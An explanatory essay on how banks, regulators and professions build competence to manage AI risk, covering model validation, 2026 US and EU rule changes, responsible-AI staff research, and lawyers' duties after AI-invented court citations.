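Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans. The builders write down its purpose, choose data from past loans and test its predictions on loans held back from training. The validators start with the design and notice that the bank used to turn away the self-employed, so the past loans went mostly to people with a salary and the model had few examples of how self-employed borrowers repay.

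The bank launches the model anyway, with a plan to monitor it. In the first year the bank makes 2,000 loans. The model predicted that 3% of them, or 60, would default, but 90 do. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, so chance alone would rarely push the number above 75. A recession could push it higher by hurting many borrowers at once, and the validators have to rule that out before they conclude that the model is inaccurate.

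They do so by splitting the loans.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 1,800 | 54 | 54 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 90 |

The model works well for salaried borrowers but badly for the self-employed, to whom the bank had recently begun advertising. A vendor would not have known about the advertisements. The validators recommend that people, rather than the model, decide on self-employed applicants until the builders have retrained it. The auditors later check that the bank followed the recommendation and that its list of models includes this one.

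Loan officers could have reported the problem earlier, but had little reason to. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warns that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. An officer with a sales target will complain when the model refuses a good customer but keep quiet when it approves a bad one. People close to the work do see the details, as advocates of mainstreaming assume, but they tend to report only the errors that work against them.

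The regulators called the validators' job "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence together. Validators have little incentive to challenge a model if their bonus rises with the number of loans. Without competence in machine learning, they might approve the average default rate and never split the table. And if they lack influence, the head of lending can ignore their report, however competent they are.

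JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in 2012 despite having a model review group. That January, the group had approved a new model for estimating possible losses at the office that made the trades. The bank's own inquiry found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled by copying and pasting, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility and made the trades look safer. The reviewers were separate from the trading office and had the formal power to refuse the model, but the inquiry found evidence that they had hurried because the office pressed them to finish.

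### What changed for banks in 2026

On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 text and 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with simpler steps for small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
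| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart, but challengers still need enough independence |
| Bought models | Validated like the bank's own | The same principles, with allowance for secret code |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
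| If a bank ignores it | Supervisors used the guidance to assess banks | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing. Regulators can act if poor control of a model makes a bank unsafe. Some of the changes have sensible reasons. A yearly review of a minor model may take validators away from a dangerous one, and JPMorgan's experience shows that a separate review group doesn't guarantee a rigorous review.

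Because the guidance excludes generative AI, it can, oddly, cover one part of a system but not another. The loan model in the example remains covered because it uses machine learning to produce a number. Suppose the bank adds a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and summarises their income for the loan model. The guidance would not cover the language model, although a mistake in its summary could change every later step. The regulators excluded such systems as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers must now sort out the hardest cases alone.

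Regulators have since begun to address this gap. By June they were asking banks how they used AI but had not yet told them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative AI and agents. The framework follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", and OCC staff wrote it with AI assistance.

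Examiners using the framework can consider what an AI system is allowed to do, how serious a failure would be and who could step in. Risk depends on the consequences rather than how advanced the technology is. The OCC's example is a simple agent that can start payments, which may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better way to classify the payment company's agent than counting its suppliers.

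*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the framework creates no new obligations for banks. Under it, examiners are also not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI would therefore become part of ordinary bank supervision, much as American regulators said climate risk should be. This time examiners at least have written material to work from. In September, the umbrella group for state examiners published similar material, with questions, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A list of questions helps a generalist begin, but recognising a bad answer takes more skill.

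### What Article 26 requires

European law gives deployers firmer duties, but only for certain uses. Article 26 of the AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk systems, a group that includes software for judging whether a person is creditworthy or for selecting job applicants. Besides assigning oversight to competent people with authority, a deployer has to

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
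- make sure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls the data;
- monitor the system and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace, and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

A deployer can do most of this without seeing inside the model. The bank would have to know its own customers well enough to notice that its self-employed applicants differed from the people in the training data. However, the law doesn't require a separate validation team, and one trained loan manager with a sales target could satisfy its wording on oversight.

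A deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A bank that starts using a general chatbot to score loan applicants may therefore legally count as the provider of a credit-scoring system. Many organisations could take on these obligations by accident, and they need some AI safety competence just to recognise when this happens.

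Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems (Jordan Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The law takes full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Deployers could use the extra 16 months to train people or to postpone hiring them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the other direction, arguing that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time without fixing this.

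The payment company is unlikely to be affected either way. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 26 would not require anyone to watch the agent, however much money it controls.

### Who does the work now

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for its 2025 report on AI governance, produced with the software company Credo AI. About 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among organisations that used AI and about 30% among those that didn't yet.

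Roughly half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. These departments are used to interpreting new rules, and a company lawyer can often delay a contract. In the bank example, they may have influence and good incentives but lack the technical competence. A lawyer would ask whether the bank may use applicants' data and how it explains a refusal, but finding that one group of borrowers defaults six times as often as the model predicts requires someone who can analyse loans.

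The survey probably exaggerates both the amount of governance and the role of privacy staff, because people who care about governance are more likely to answer and the IAPP is a privacy association. "Working on" governance could also mean anything from having a full validation team to having a draft policy.

Some companies have instead appointed a chief AI officer. IBM found that 26% of the organisations it surveyed had one, up from about 11% two years earlier. Their job is often to get the company to use more AI, which makes them poorly placed to challenge that use. The EU's code for AI developers avoids this conflict by having a different executive monitor the risks.

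Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a more serious effort at the most advanced deployers, which check vendors, review proposed uses and monitor systems as they run. But each organisation is building these controls largely from scratch, without shared standards that would let an insurer or regulator recognise good work. A small company is unlikely to manage this alone, and would probably do better to hire an outside specialist for a few days and give one employee the authority to switch the agent off.

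There is little evidence on how much difference AI risk staff make in organisations that use AI. Sinch, which sells software for communicating with customers, surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in 2026. Among organisations that had AI agents talking to customers, 74% had shut down an agent or returned to an earlier version. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance.

Supporters of local competence read this as a sign that well-run organisations detect failures that others miss. This is plausible, since an organisation that never withdraws an agent may not be looking for failures. But organisations with mature governance may also run more agents, or riskier ones, and so have more to withdraw. The survey would be more informative if it had measured failures per agent and how many customers each failure affected before someone noticed.

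### What blocks responsible-AI staff

Researchers have learned more from interviewing the staff. Most of these studies took place at technology companies, where the job often has "ethics" or "responsible AI" in its title and covers problems such as biased decisions.

In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, the employees who had to turn public promises about ethics into changes in products. The researchers describe three beliefs that limited ethics owners: that talented engineers can judge what is right without outside help, that technology can solve most problems, and that a company can do only what the market rewards. It was much easier for an ethics owner to propose a new checklist or software tool than to propose that the company not build something profitable.

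Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents for a study published in 2021. Most organisations acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and had no settled process for finding problems earlier. Responsible-AI work often depended on people doing it on top of their main job, and companies struggled to measure it in a way that counted in appraisals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that employees will favour tasks a manager can measure over such work.

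Sanna Ali and colleagues reported similar obstacles in 2023, after interviewing 25 people who worked on AI ethics. Product launches took priority, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on to make changes. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

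Some staff found ways around these obstacles. In another 2023 study, Wesley Deng and colleagues worked with 23 practitioners from 17 companies and found that they often attached fairness checks to processes their colleagues already had to follow, such as privacy reviews. This gives the checks a place in the schedule and some of the existing process's authority. The practitioners worried that it also compromised the checks, because a question about whether a model treats people fairly can be reduced to the parts that fit on a privacy form.

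Ordinary engineers also have limited authority. David Widder and colleagues gathered ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, including people outside large technology companies. Many could identify a problem but not resolve it, because they feared for their jobs or their organisations rewarded carrying on. More training in recognising hazards would have helped them little.

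People who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated, and their accounts don't show how many hazards they caught or missed. The interviews also mostly predate AI agents. Still, studies using different methods found the same shortages of time, measurable goals and power that security champions reported. Banks may do better, because a validator can point to a supervisor who will ask about the model. That support weakened in the United States in 2026, when regulators stopped criticising banks merely for departing from the guidance.

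### Resilience across institutions

Staff at organisations that use AI can also help when nobody has prevented a failure. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. They therefore want to reform institutions as well as models.

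Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital with a resilient triage system would have nurses who can still sort patients when the software fails, and they would practise doing so. A resilient payment company could freeze its AI agent, pay urgent invoices by hand and trace the transfers it needs to recall. Staff could do most of this without knowing why the model failed.

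Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier given an example of what a developer can't see. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketing message from a phishing attempt, because the wording may be the same. The danger is in the link or attachment, which the recipient's mail filter can examine. The phishing experiments support placing a defence at the recipient's end, since a warning above the email reduced clicks far more than training did.

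Having competent staff at every institution doesn't guarantee resilience across the system, though. If 30 banks buy the same loan model, each bank's validators see only that bank's defaults, and all 30 may restrict lending to the same people in the same week. Someone has to compare the banks, and a supervisor is the obvious candidate. Regulators appear to be moving in this direction. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with efforts to contain the growing risks.

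People who expect AI to soon become much more dangerous have a strong reply to the case for resilience. Recovery depends on enough people and institutions surviving to carry it out, so it would be impossible after the human extinction that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fears. On this view, money for improving local procedures would be better spent on making models safe or delaying them.

Institutions also learn slowly. British banks and insurers had seven years to meet the Bank of England's expectations on climate risk, and their progress is still uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could answer that slow institutions will also adopt AI slowly, which gives them time to prepare. That answer is reasonable for a hospital's own triage software but much weaker for outside attacks, because a criminal can use a new model against the hospital long before the hospital decides whether to buy it.

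## Duties written into the professions: climate risk, then AI

A slow institution may still employ people who answer to a professional body, which can place a duty on all its members at once. Writing the duty is easier than getting members to act on it. Solicitors, actuaries and accountants have had several years to respond to climate risk. Lawyers have had since 2023 to respond to AI, and courts have recorded their mistakes in unusual detail.

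### From guidance to discipline

A profession typically makes a new risk part of its members' duties in five steps. Its professional body publishes guidance, and courses follow. Examiners add questions about the risk for new entrants. The profession then comes to regard knowledge of the risk as part of the general duty of competence. Finally, a member who ignored the risk faces discipline or loses a negligence claim.

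Guidance can warn solicitors that a house beside a river may become uninsurable before the buyer has paid off the mortgage, but nobody checks whether they have read it. A course leaves a record of attendance. An exam tests knowledge, but only newcomers take it. If careers last 40 years and a fortieth of the profession retires and is replaced each year, only a quarter of its members will have taken a new exam after ten years.

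The general duty of competence applies to everyone immediately, but it is vague enough for a solicitor to believe that flood risk is the surveyor's responsibility. When a solicitor loses a negligence claim over flood risk, it becomes clear that the duty covers it. Insurers may then ask every law firm about flood searches before renewing its cover.

The early steps are mostly statements of intent, and behaviour is more likely to change once somebody checks the work or has to pay for a mistake. Guidance can still have a delayed effect, because a court deciding what a competent solicitor would have done may look at what the profession advised at the time.

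### Solicitors and the riverside house

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, promised climate guidance in October 2021 and published it in April 2023. The guidance, *Impact of climate change on solicitors*, is for all members, including those who work in companies' legal departments. It covers how firms run their own business and how climate risk affects the advice they give. In the launch announcement, *Milestone climate change guidance for solicitors*, the Law Society's president encouraged solicitors to "take the initiative" in understanding these risks.

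The Solicitors Regulation Authority, not the Law Society, disciplines solicitors. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the regulator supports the guidance but hasn't adopted it as its regulatory position. A solicitor who ignores the guidance therefore doesn't automatically break a rule.

A negligence claim is the more realistic threat. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Law Society’s guidance on climate change* explains that, under the guidance, competent solicitors learn how climate risk affects their own field and are ready to discuss bringing in a specialist. This is close to a champion's job, since the solicitor has to recognise a flood risk but not model it. The same article describes a 2022 paper in which Sarah de Gay, a law professor, asked whether solicitors could risk not advising on climate at all and answered "a definite and resounding no".

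Many of the solicitors who handle house purchases disagreed. Groundsure's *Climate Risk and the Retainer* describes large commercial firms with environmental practices that embraced the guidance, and conveyancing firms that argued climate change was not a legal issue and that other professionals were better placed to advise. Groundsure sells environmental reports to conveyancers, so it would gain if they changed their minds. If its account is right, uptake was highest in firms that already had specialists and lowest in firms that advise home buyers, some of whom are buying on flood plains.

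The Law Society followed up in May 2025 with a practice note on property. The note is not legally binding, and Groundsure (2025) expected it to require little or no change from solicitors who already considered climate risk. In the Law Society's *New guidance to help solicitors navigate climate change in property transactions*, a property lawyer reassured conveyancers that the note offered "support, not additional duties". Yet the Law Society tells members on its *Climate change* page that climate change affects their professional duties. A conveyancer could therefore quote Law Society material to justify either doing more or doing nothing.

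These reactions are weak evidence about what solicitors now tell their clients. A researcher could learn more by sampling purchases in flood-prone areas before and after April 2023 and counting how often the solicitor ordered a climate search and explained the result to the buyer.

### Actuaries and accountants

Actuaries estimate how much money pension schemes and insurers need to meet future payments. In 2017 their British professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, issued a risk alert telling members to understand how far their calculations and advice accounted for climate risk, and to be clear about this with clients. An actuary could comply by writing that the calculation left climate out, which would still help a client who had assumed it was included.

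Actuaries gained more reason to act in October 2021, when the law began requiring trustees of Britain's largest pension schemes to consider how climate scenarios would affect their funds and publish a report. Many trustees turned to actuaries for help, but far more people could run a climate model than could judge its quality. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), the Institute and researchers at the University of Exeter warned that many models used in finance badly understated the damage from severe warming. Central banks later had the opposite problem when they used a formula that predicted very large losses but was based on a flawed study.

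Accounting standards have more force than a risk alert because an auditor has to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow them. In November 2020 the foundation behind the international standards explained that they already required companies to consider climate wherever it materially affected their accounts.

Suppose a coal-fired power station is in a company's books at £390 million and earns £40 million a year. If it runs for another 20 years, those earnings are worth £393 million today at a discount rate of 8%, so the company can leave the book value unchanged. If climate policy will close the plant after ten years, the earnings are worth only £268 million, and the company has to write off £122 million. Any accountant can do this calculation, but it is harder to know enough about climate policy to question the 20-year assumption.

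*Flying Blind* (2021), a report by the think tank Carbon Tracker, examined the 2020 accounts of 107 companies with high emissions. More than 70% of the companies gave no sign that they had considered climate when preparing the figures, and 80% of the auditors gave no sign that they had checked. Carbon Tracker campaigns on the subject. Some companies may also have considered climate and found no material effect, though that is harder to believe of companies like oil producers, which made up most of the sample.

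Some companies did change their accounts. In June 2020 BP lowered its long-term forecast of oil prices and announced write-downs of up to $17.5 billion, partly because it expected the pandemic to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. The announcement came five months before the explanation of the standards appeared, and after years of pressure from investors. Investors could cite the standards to support their demands, but much of the pressure for change came from the investors themselves.

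### A lawyer's duty to understand AI

Most American lawyers had a duty to understand technology before ChatGPT. The American Bar Association (ABA) added one to its model rules in 2012, and each state then decided whether to adopt it. California became the 39th state to adopt the duty in March 2021, according to LawNext's *California Becomes 39th State to Adopt Duty of Technology Competence* (2021). California lawyers have to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

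In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He didn't need a rule about AI, because lawyers who sign a court paper already vouch for the law in it.

The ABA gave more specific advice in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts. They also have to protect clients' secrets, supervise colleagues who use AI, and charge fairly for work that AI has made faster. How carefully they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion isn't binding by itself, because state courts and bars make the enforceable rules.

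In June 2025 England's High Court dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done using AI. The judges wrote that guidance alone was insufficient and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

Several American states and courts have since replaced the general duty with a specific task. Florida's Supreme Court issued a rule in 2026 requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (Rabb, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, 2026; quoted in UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). A lawyer's signature now counts as a statement that the lawyer has done this (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*). Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to check AI output independently,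 and threaten sanctions that could end the case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

California's rule is broader. From January 2027, its lawyers may not file a paper containing any citation they have not personally verified. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports that the law firm Holland & Knight reads this to include citations from a junior colleague or an old brief as well as from AI. The rule directly addresses diffusion of responsibility, because a lawyer can no longer assume that whoever drafted the brief checked it.

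A federal appeals court in Denver adopted a similar rule in November 2026. From the start of 2027, everyone who files there must certify that a human has verified all authorities and quotations. If someone breaks the rule, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, decide the appeal against the offender, fine them, or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

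These rules require less judgement than the ABA's Opinion 512, which leaves lawyers to decide how much checking is enough. Under the newer rules, they must look up every case. If that takes five minutes per citation, a brief with 40 citations needs three hours and 20 minutes of checking. Careful lawyers were already doing this work, but it offsets some of the time that AI had saved.

Professional bodies are still adding guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 96 pages long, and Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* describes a proposal to write AI into the national model rules. In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the state bar to put parts of its AI guidance into the binding rules and to consider AI agents. The State Bar of California responded with *Proposed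 Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

Discipline depends on judges being willing to start it. One Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 over several motions with invented cases and quotations. A fine of $1,000 would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

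### What the count of invented citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations and other false material from AI. It held 712 cases in December 2025, when he was finding five or six a day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

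The running total has more than tripled in a year, although new cases became less frequent during 2026. The last column below shows each figure divided by the number of days.

| 2026 | New cases | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

The last figure will probably rise. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 for earlier years. That is 232 more than the database held in December 2025, and even six new cases a day for that whole month would add only 186, so Charlotin seems to have found dozens of older cases later. Such late discoveries are less likely to account for the decline over the first three quarters.

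Even a real increase would not show that lawyers had stopped taking the duty seriously, because their use of AI has grown so much. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year and 1% of them, or 100, contain an invented case. If they file 50,000 the next year and the rate falls to 0.4%, the number still doubles to 200. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases, and people now send Charlotin examples.

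Many of the people in the database are not bound by a professional duty. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the American cases up to October 2025 and found 114 involving lawyers or their staff and 160 involving people who represented themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In his provisional count, 64% of the cases concern people without a lawyer, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the shares are not error rates for the two groups.

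Documented cases are also rare. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 among roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells software to lawyers and has reason to reassure them. The 40 million include millions of cases in which nobody used AI or wrote a brief, and the 955 exclude every false citation that nobody noticed. The true rate among briefs written with AI must be higher, possibly much higher.

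A falling count is no better evidence of the duty's effect than a rising one. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, which would have reduced the errors even if no lawyer had become more careful. The errors are also changing. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to catch, because an opponent can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it.

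In the cases where lawyers failed in this duty, Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. That may partly be because many American firms are small, but a lawyer who works alone also has nobody to review a brief. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them in four within 30 days, so a court's warning didn't always come in time to prevent the next mistake. In some cases, a local firm filed a brief that another firm had written.

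Some lawyers also trusted tools built for legal research. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from such tools. Newer versions may do better, but the result still matters for a duty of competence, because lawyers who had heard only that ChatGPT invents cases could reasonably have thought a specialist product was safe.

Training didn't keep fake quotations out of a court filing at one firm that had taken AI seriously. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the filing said about the cases. He presumably knew that AI makes things up, but he hadn't gone back to read the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally and spared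 the firm.

Pfefferkorn doubts that ethics opinions and courses will reach everyone, and suggests requiring every lawyer in every court to declare that they understand that AI is unreliable. She expects some to sign and then file briefs citing invented cases anyway. Researchers could use the Denver court's rule to test this. They could take random briefs from that court and from similar courts without such a rule, before and after January 2027, and compare the citations with court records. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks' article, offers free tools for checking citations. A random sample would include errors that no judge noticed, and researchers could separate lawyers' errors from everyone else's.

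### Codes that few software engineers have to follow

A lawyer who loses a licence can't practise, but most software engineers work without one. American states license engineers who offer their services to the public, but most exempt those who work on their own employer's products. In 2013 the council that writes the licensing exams introduced one for software engineering. It dropped the exam in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. The country has about 1.7 million software developers. In Britain, engineers can earn a chartered title, but nobody needs one to write software.

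Voluntary codes can be demanding. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, revised its code in 2018 and asked members to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. A member who breaks the code can lose membership but keep their job. The code for American professional engineers puts public safety first and asks engineers to notify the proper authority if someone overrules them in a way that endangers life. Engineers who break this code may lose their licence, but few of the people who build AI models hold one.

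Reading a code may also change very little. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the ACM's code in 2018 with 63 students and 105 professional developers, who decided what to do in 11 situations. Those who had seen the code chose no differently from those who had not. People in an experiment have nothing to lose by choosing the ethical option, so a difference should have been easier to find there than at work. But those who saw the code read it only briefly, and the study didn't test the effect of years of training or a real threat of discipline.

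Universities could reach people earlier. ABET, which accredits American engineering and computing degrees, expects computing graduates to make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles. Its general criteria leave the content to each university, so a privacy course that never mentions dangerous AI systems could satisfy them. Accreditation is also optional in computing, and some leading departments don't have it.

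Some universities now mainstream ethics by teaching it inside technical courses. Since 2017, philosophers at Harvard have taught sessions in computer science courses, so that students learning to build a system also discuss whom it could harm. Evaluations of similar programmes are encouraging but narrow. Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported in 2022 that such sessions made students more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it. Kopec and colleagues at Northeastern University found in 2023 that sessions there improved students' moral attitudes and made them feel better prepared for their careers.

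Confidence is an unreliable measure of success. Employees in one of the phishing trials felt safer after training but clicked on phishing links more often. A better evaluation would give students a flawed system a year later, such as a payment agent with permission to add new recipients, and test whether those who took the sessions were more likely to notice the flaw. It would also need to follow some of them into jobs where a manager wants to launch a system.

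### Existing regulators and specialist institutes

Governments have tried to spread competence and concentrate it at the same time. In March 2023 Britain chose to regulate AI through its existing regulators, such as those for medicines, broadcasting and finance, instead of creating a single AI regulator. It asked them to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. Less than a month later it announced £100 million for a specialist taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute.

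The difference in funding was large. In early 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills. A dozen regulators sharing that equally would each get about £830,000, enough to employ a handful of specialists for a year or two. In May, a parliamentary committee called the sum "clearly insufficient".

Regulators' own accounts also pointed to a shortage. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, consulted regulators for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) and found gaps in their skills and readiness. They proposed a shared centre of expertise that regulators could call on. In a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, 70% of the government bodies that replied called skills a barrier to using AI. Judging a company's claim that its AI is safe takes more skill than using AI.

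Training every regulator to a high standard would not close the gaps between them. The payment company is neither a bank nor a hospital, and its agent handles invoices, so no British regulator has an obvious reason to inspect the agent.

In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger criticised the specialist half of the British plan, objecting that the taskforce wanted almost exclusively technical experts. They argue that engineers who designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man produced cars that were more dangerous for women. During the pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. They add that machine learning researchers have no special training in deciding which harms are significant or whose values an AI system should follow.

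Vallor and Luger's examples support a wider mix of specialists more clearly than they support relying on existing regulators. Medical regulators had allowed pulse oximeters onto the market and, despite years of experience, had not fixed the problem. A specialist institute could hire doctors, psychologists and lawyers. They also wrote before the institute had tested many models, so they were judging its recruitment plans rather than its work.

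The United States made a similar split inside its government. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the next administration kept the post. Both administrations gave the officers the job of promoting AI as well as managing its risks. The officers can waive the minimum safeguards for a particular use if they explain why in writing. Many already had another job, such as chief information officer. They know their agency well, but the same person may have to both encourage a project and restrain it.

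The US Commerce Department has specialists in its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institute was to test models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, but it relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's institute also began without the legal power to demand a model or block its release. An existing regulator, such as one for medicines, can keep a product off the market but may have few people who can test the AI model inside it.

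A formal instruction doesn't guarantee that agencies build the skill. In 2020 the White House asked American regulators to publish plans explaining their legal powers over AI. Two years later, Lawrence, Cui and Ho at Stanford University found plans from only about one in eight of the agencies they examined. Some of the others may have had little to report, but an agency that hasn't worked out its powers is unlikely to have trained inspectors to use them.

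### How Article 4 changed

The EU's duty on AI literacy reaches far more people than any professional code. Article 4 of the AI Act covers the staff of every organisation that provides or uses AI systems, as well as contractors and others who operate the systems on its behalf. Until July 2026, these organisations had to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy, in the original wording quoted in the European Commission's *Article 4*. Now they only have to support the development of AI literacy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this duty "mandatory but measured".

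The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. Lawmakers had heard that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They wrote that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The concern about a strict duty is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. It is less convincing for a large employer whose staff operate hundreds of agents, but the amendment relaxed the duty for both.

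Some of the work moved to public bodies. The Commission and national governments must now support organisations, and as part of this the Commission must publish practical examples. A board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. Small companies could benefit more from this than from a stricter duty that they would have met with a half-hour video.

The change matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a clerk who has watched such a video lets an agent pay a false invoice. An inspector could have asked under the old wording whether the clerk knew enough for the job. Under the new wording, the employer can answer that it took a measure and kept a record. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to record what their training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and to evaluate regularly whether it met its aims. Only the evaluation could show that anyone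 learned something, but a hurried organisation will find it easier to produce an attendance list.

The stricter wording was never properly tested. It applied from February 2025, but the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, before national authorities were due to start enforcing the stricter version in August.

### Using AI well and judging severe risks

Nearly all of these duties concern competence in using AI. Lawyers have to check citations, protect secrets and bill honestly. The New York guidelines have chapters on bias, verification, recorded conversations and fees. A lawyer could meet all of these duties without knowing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

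That is mostly sensible, because a lawyer's duties protect clients and courts, but severe risks fall largely on strangers. Of the professions considered here, engineering's codes come closest to covering them, since engineers owe a duty to the public. Engineering is also the profession in which the people who build AI are least likely to need a licence. The AI Act's legal definition of literacy does include awareness of the "possible harm" AI can cause. A basic course can explain that dangerous abilities exist, but it can't teach an office worker to measure them.

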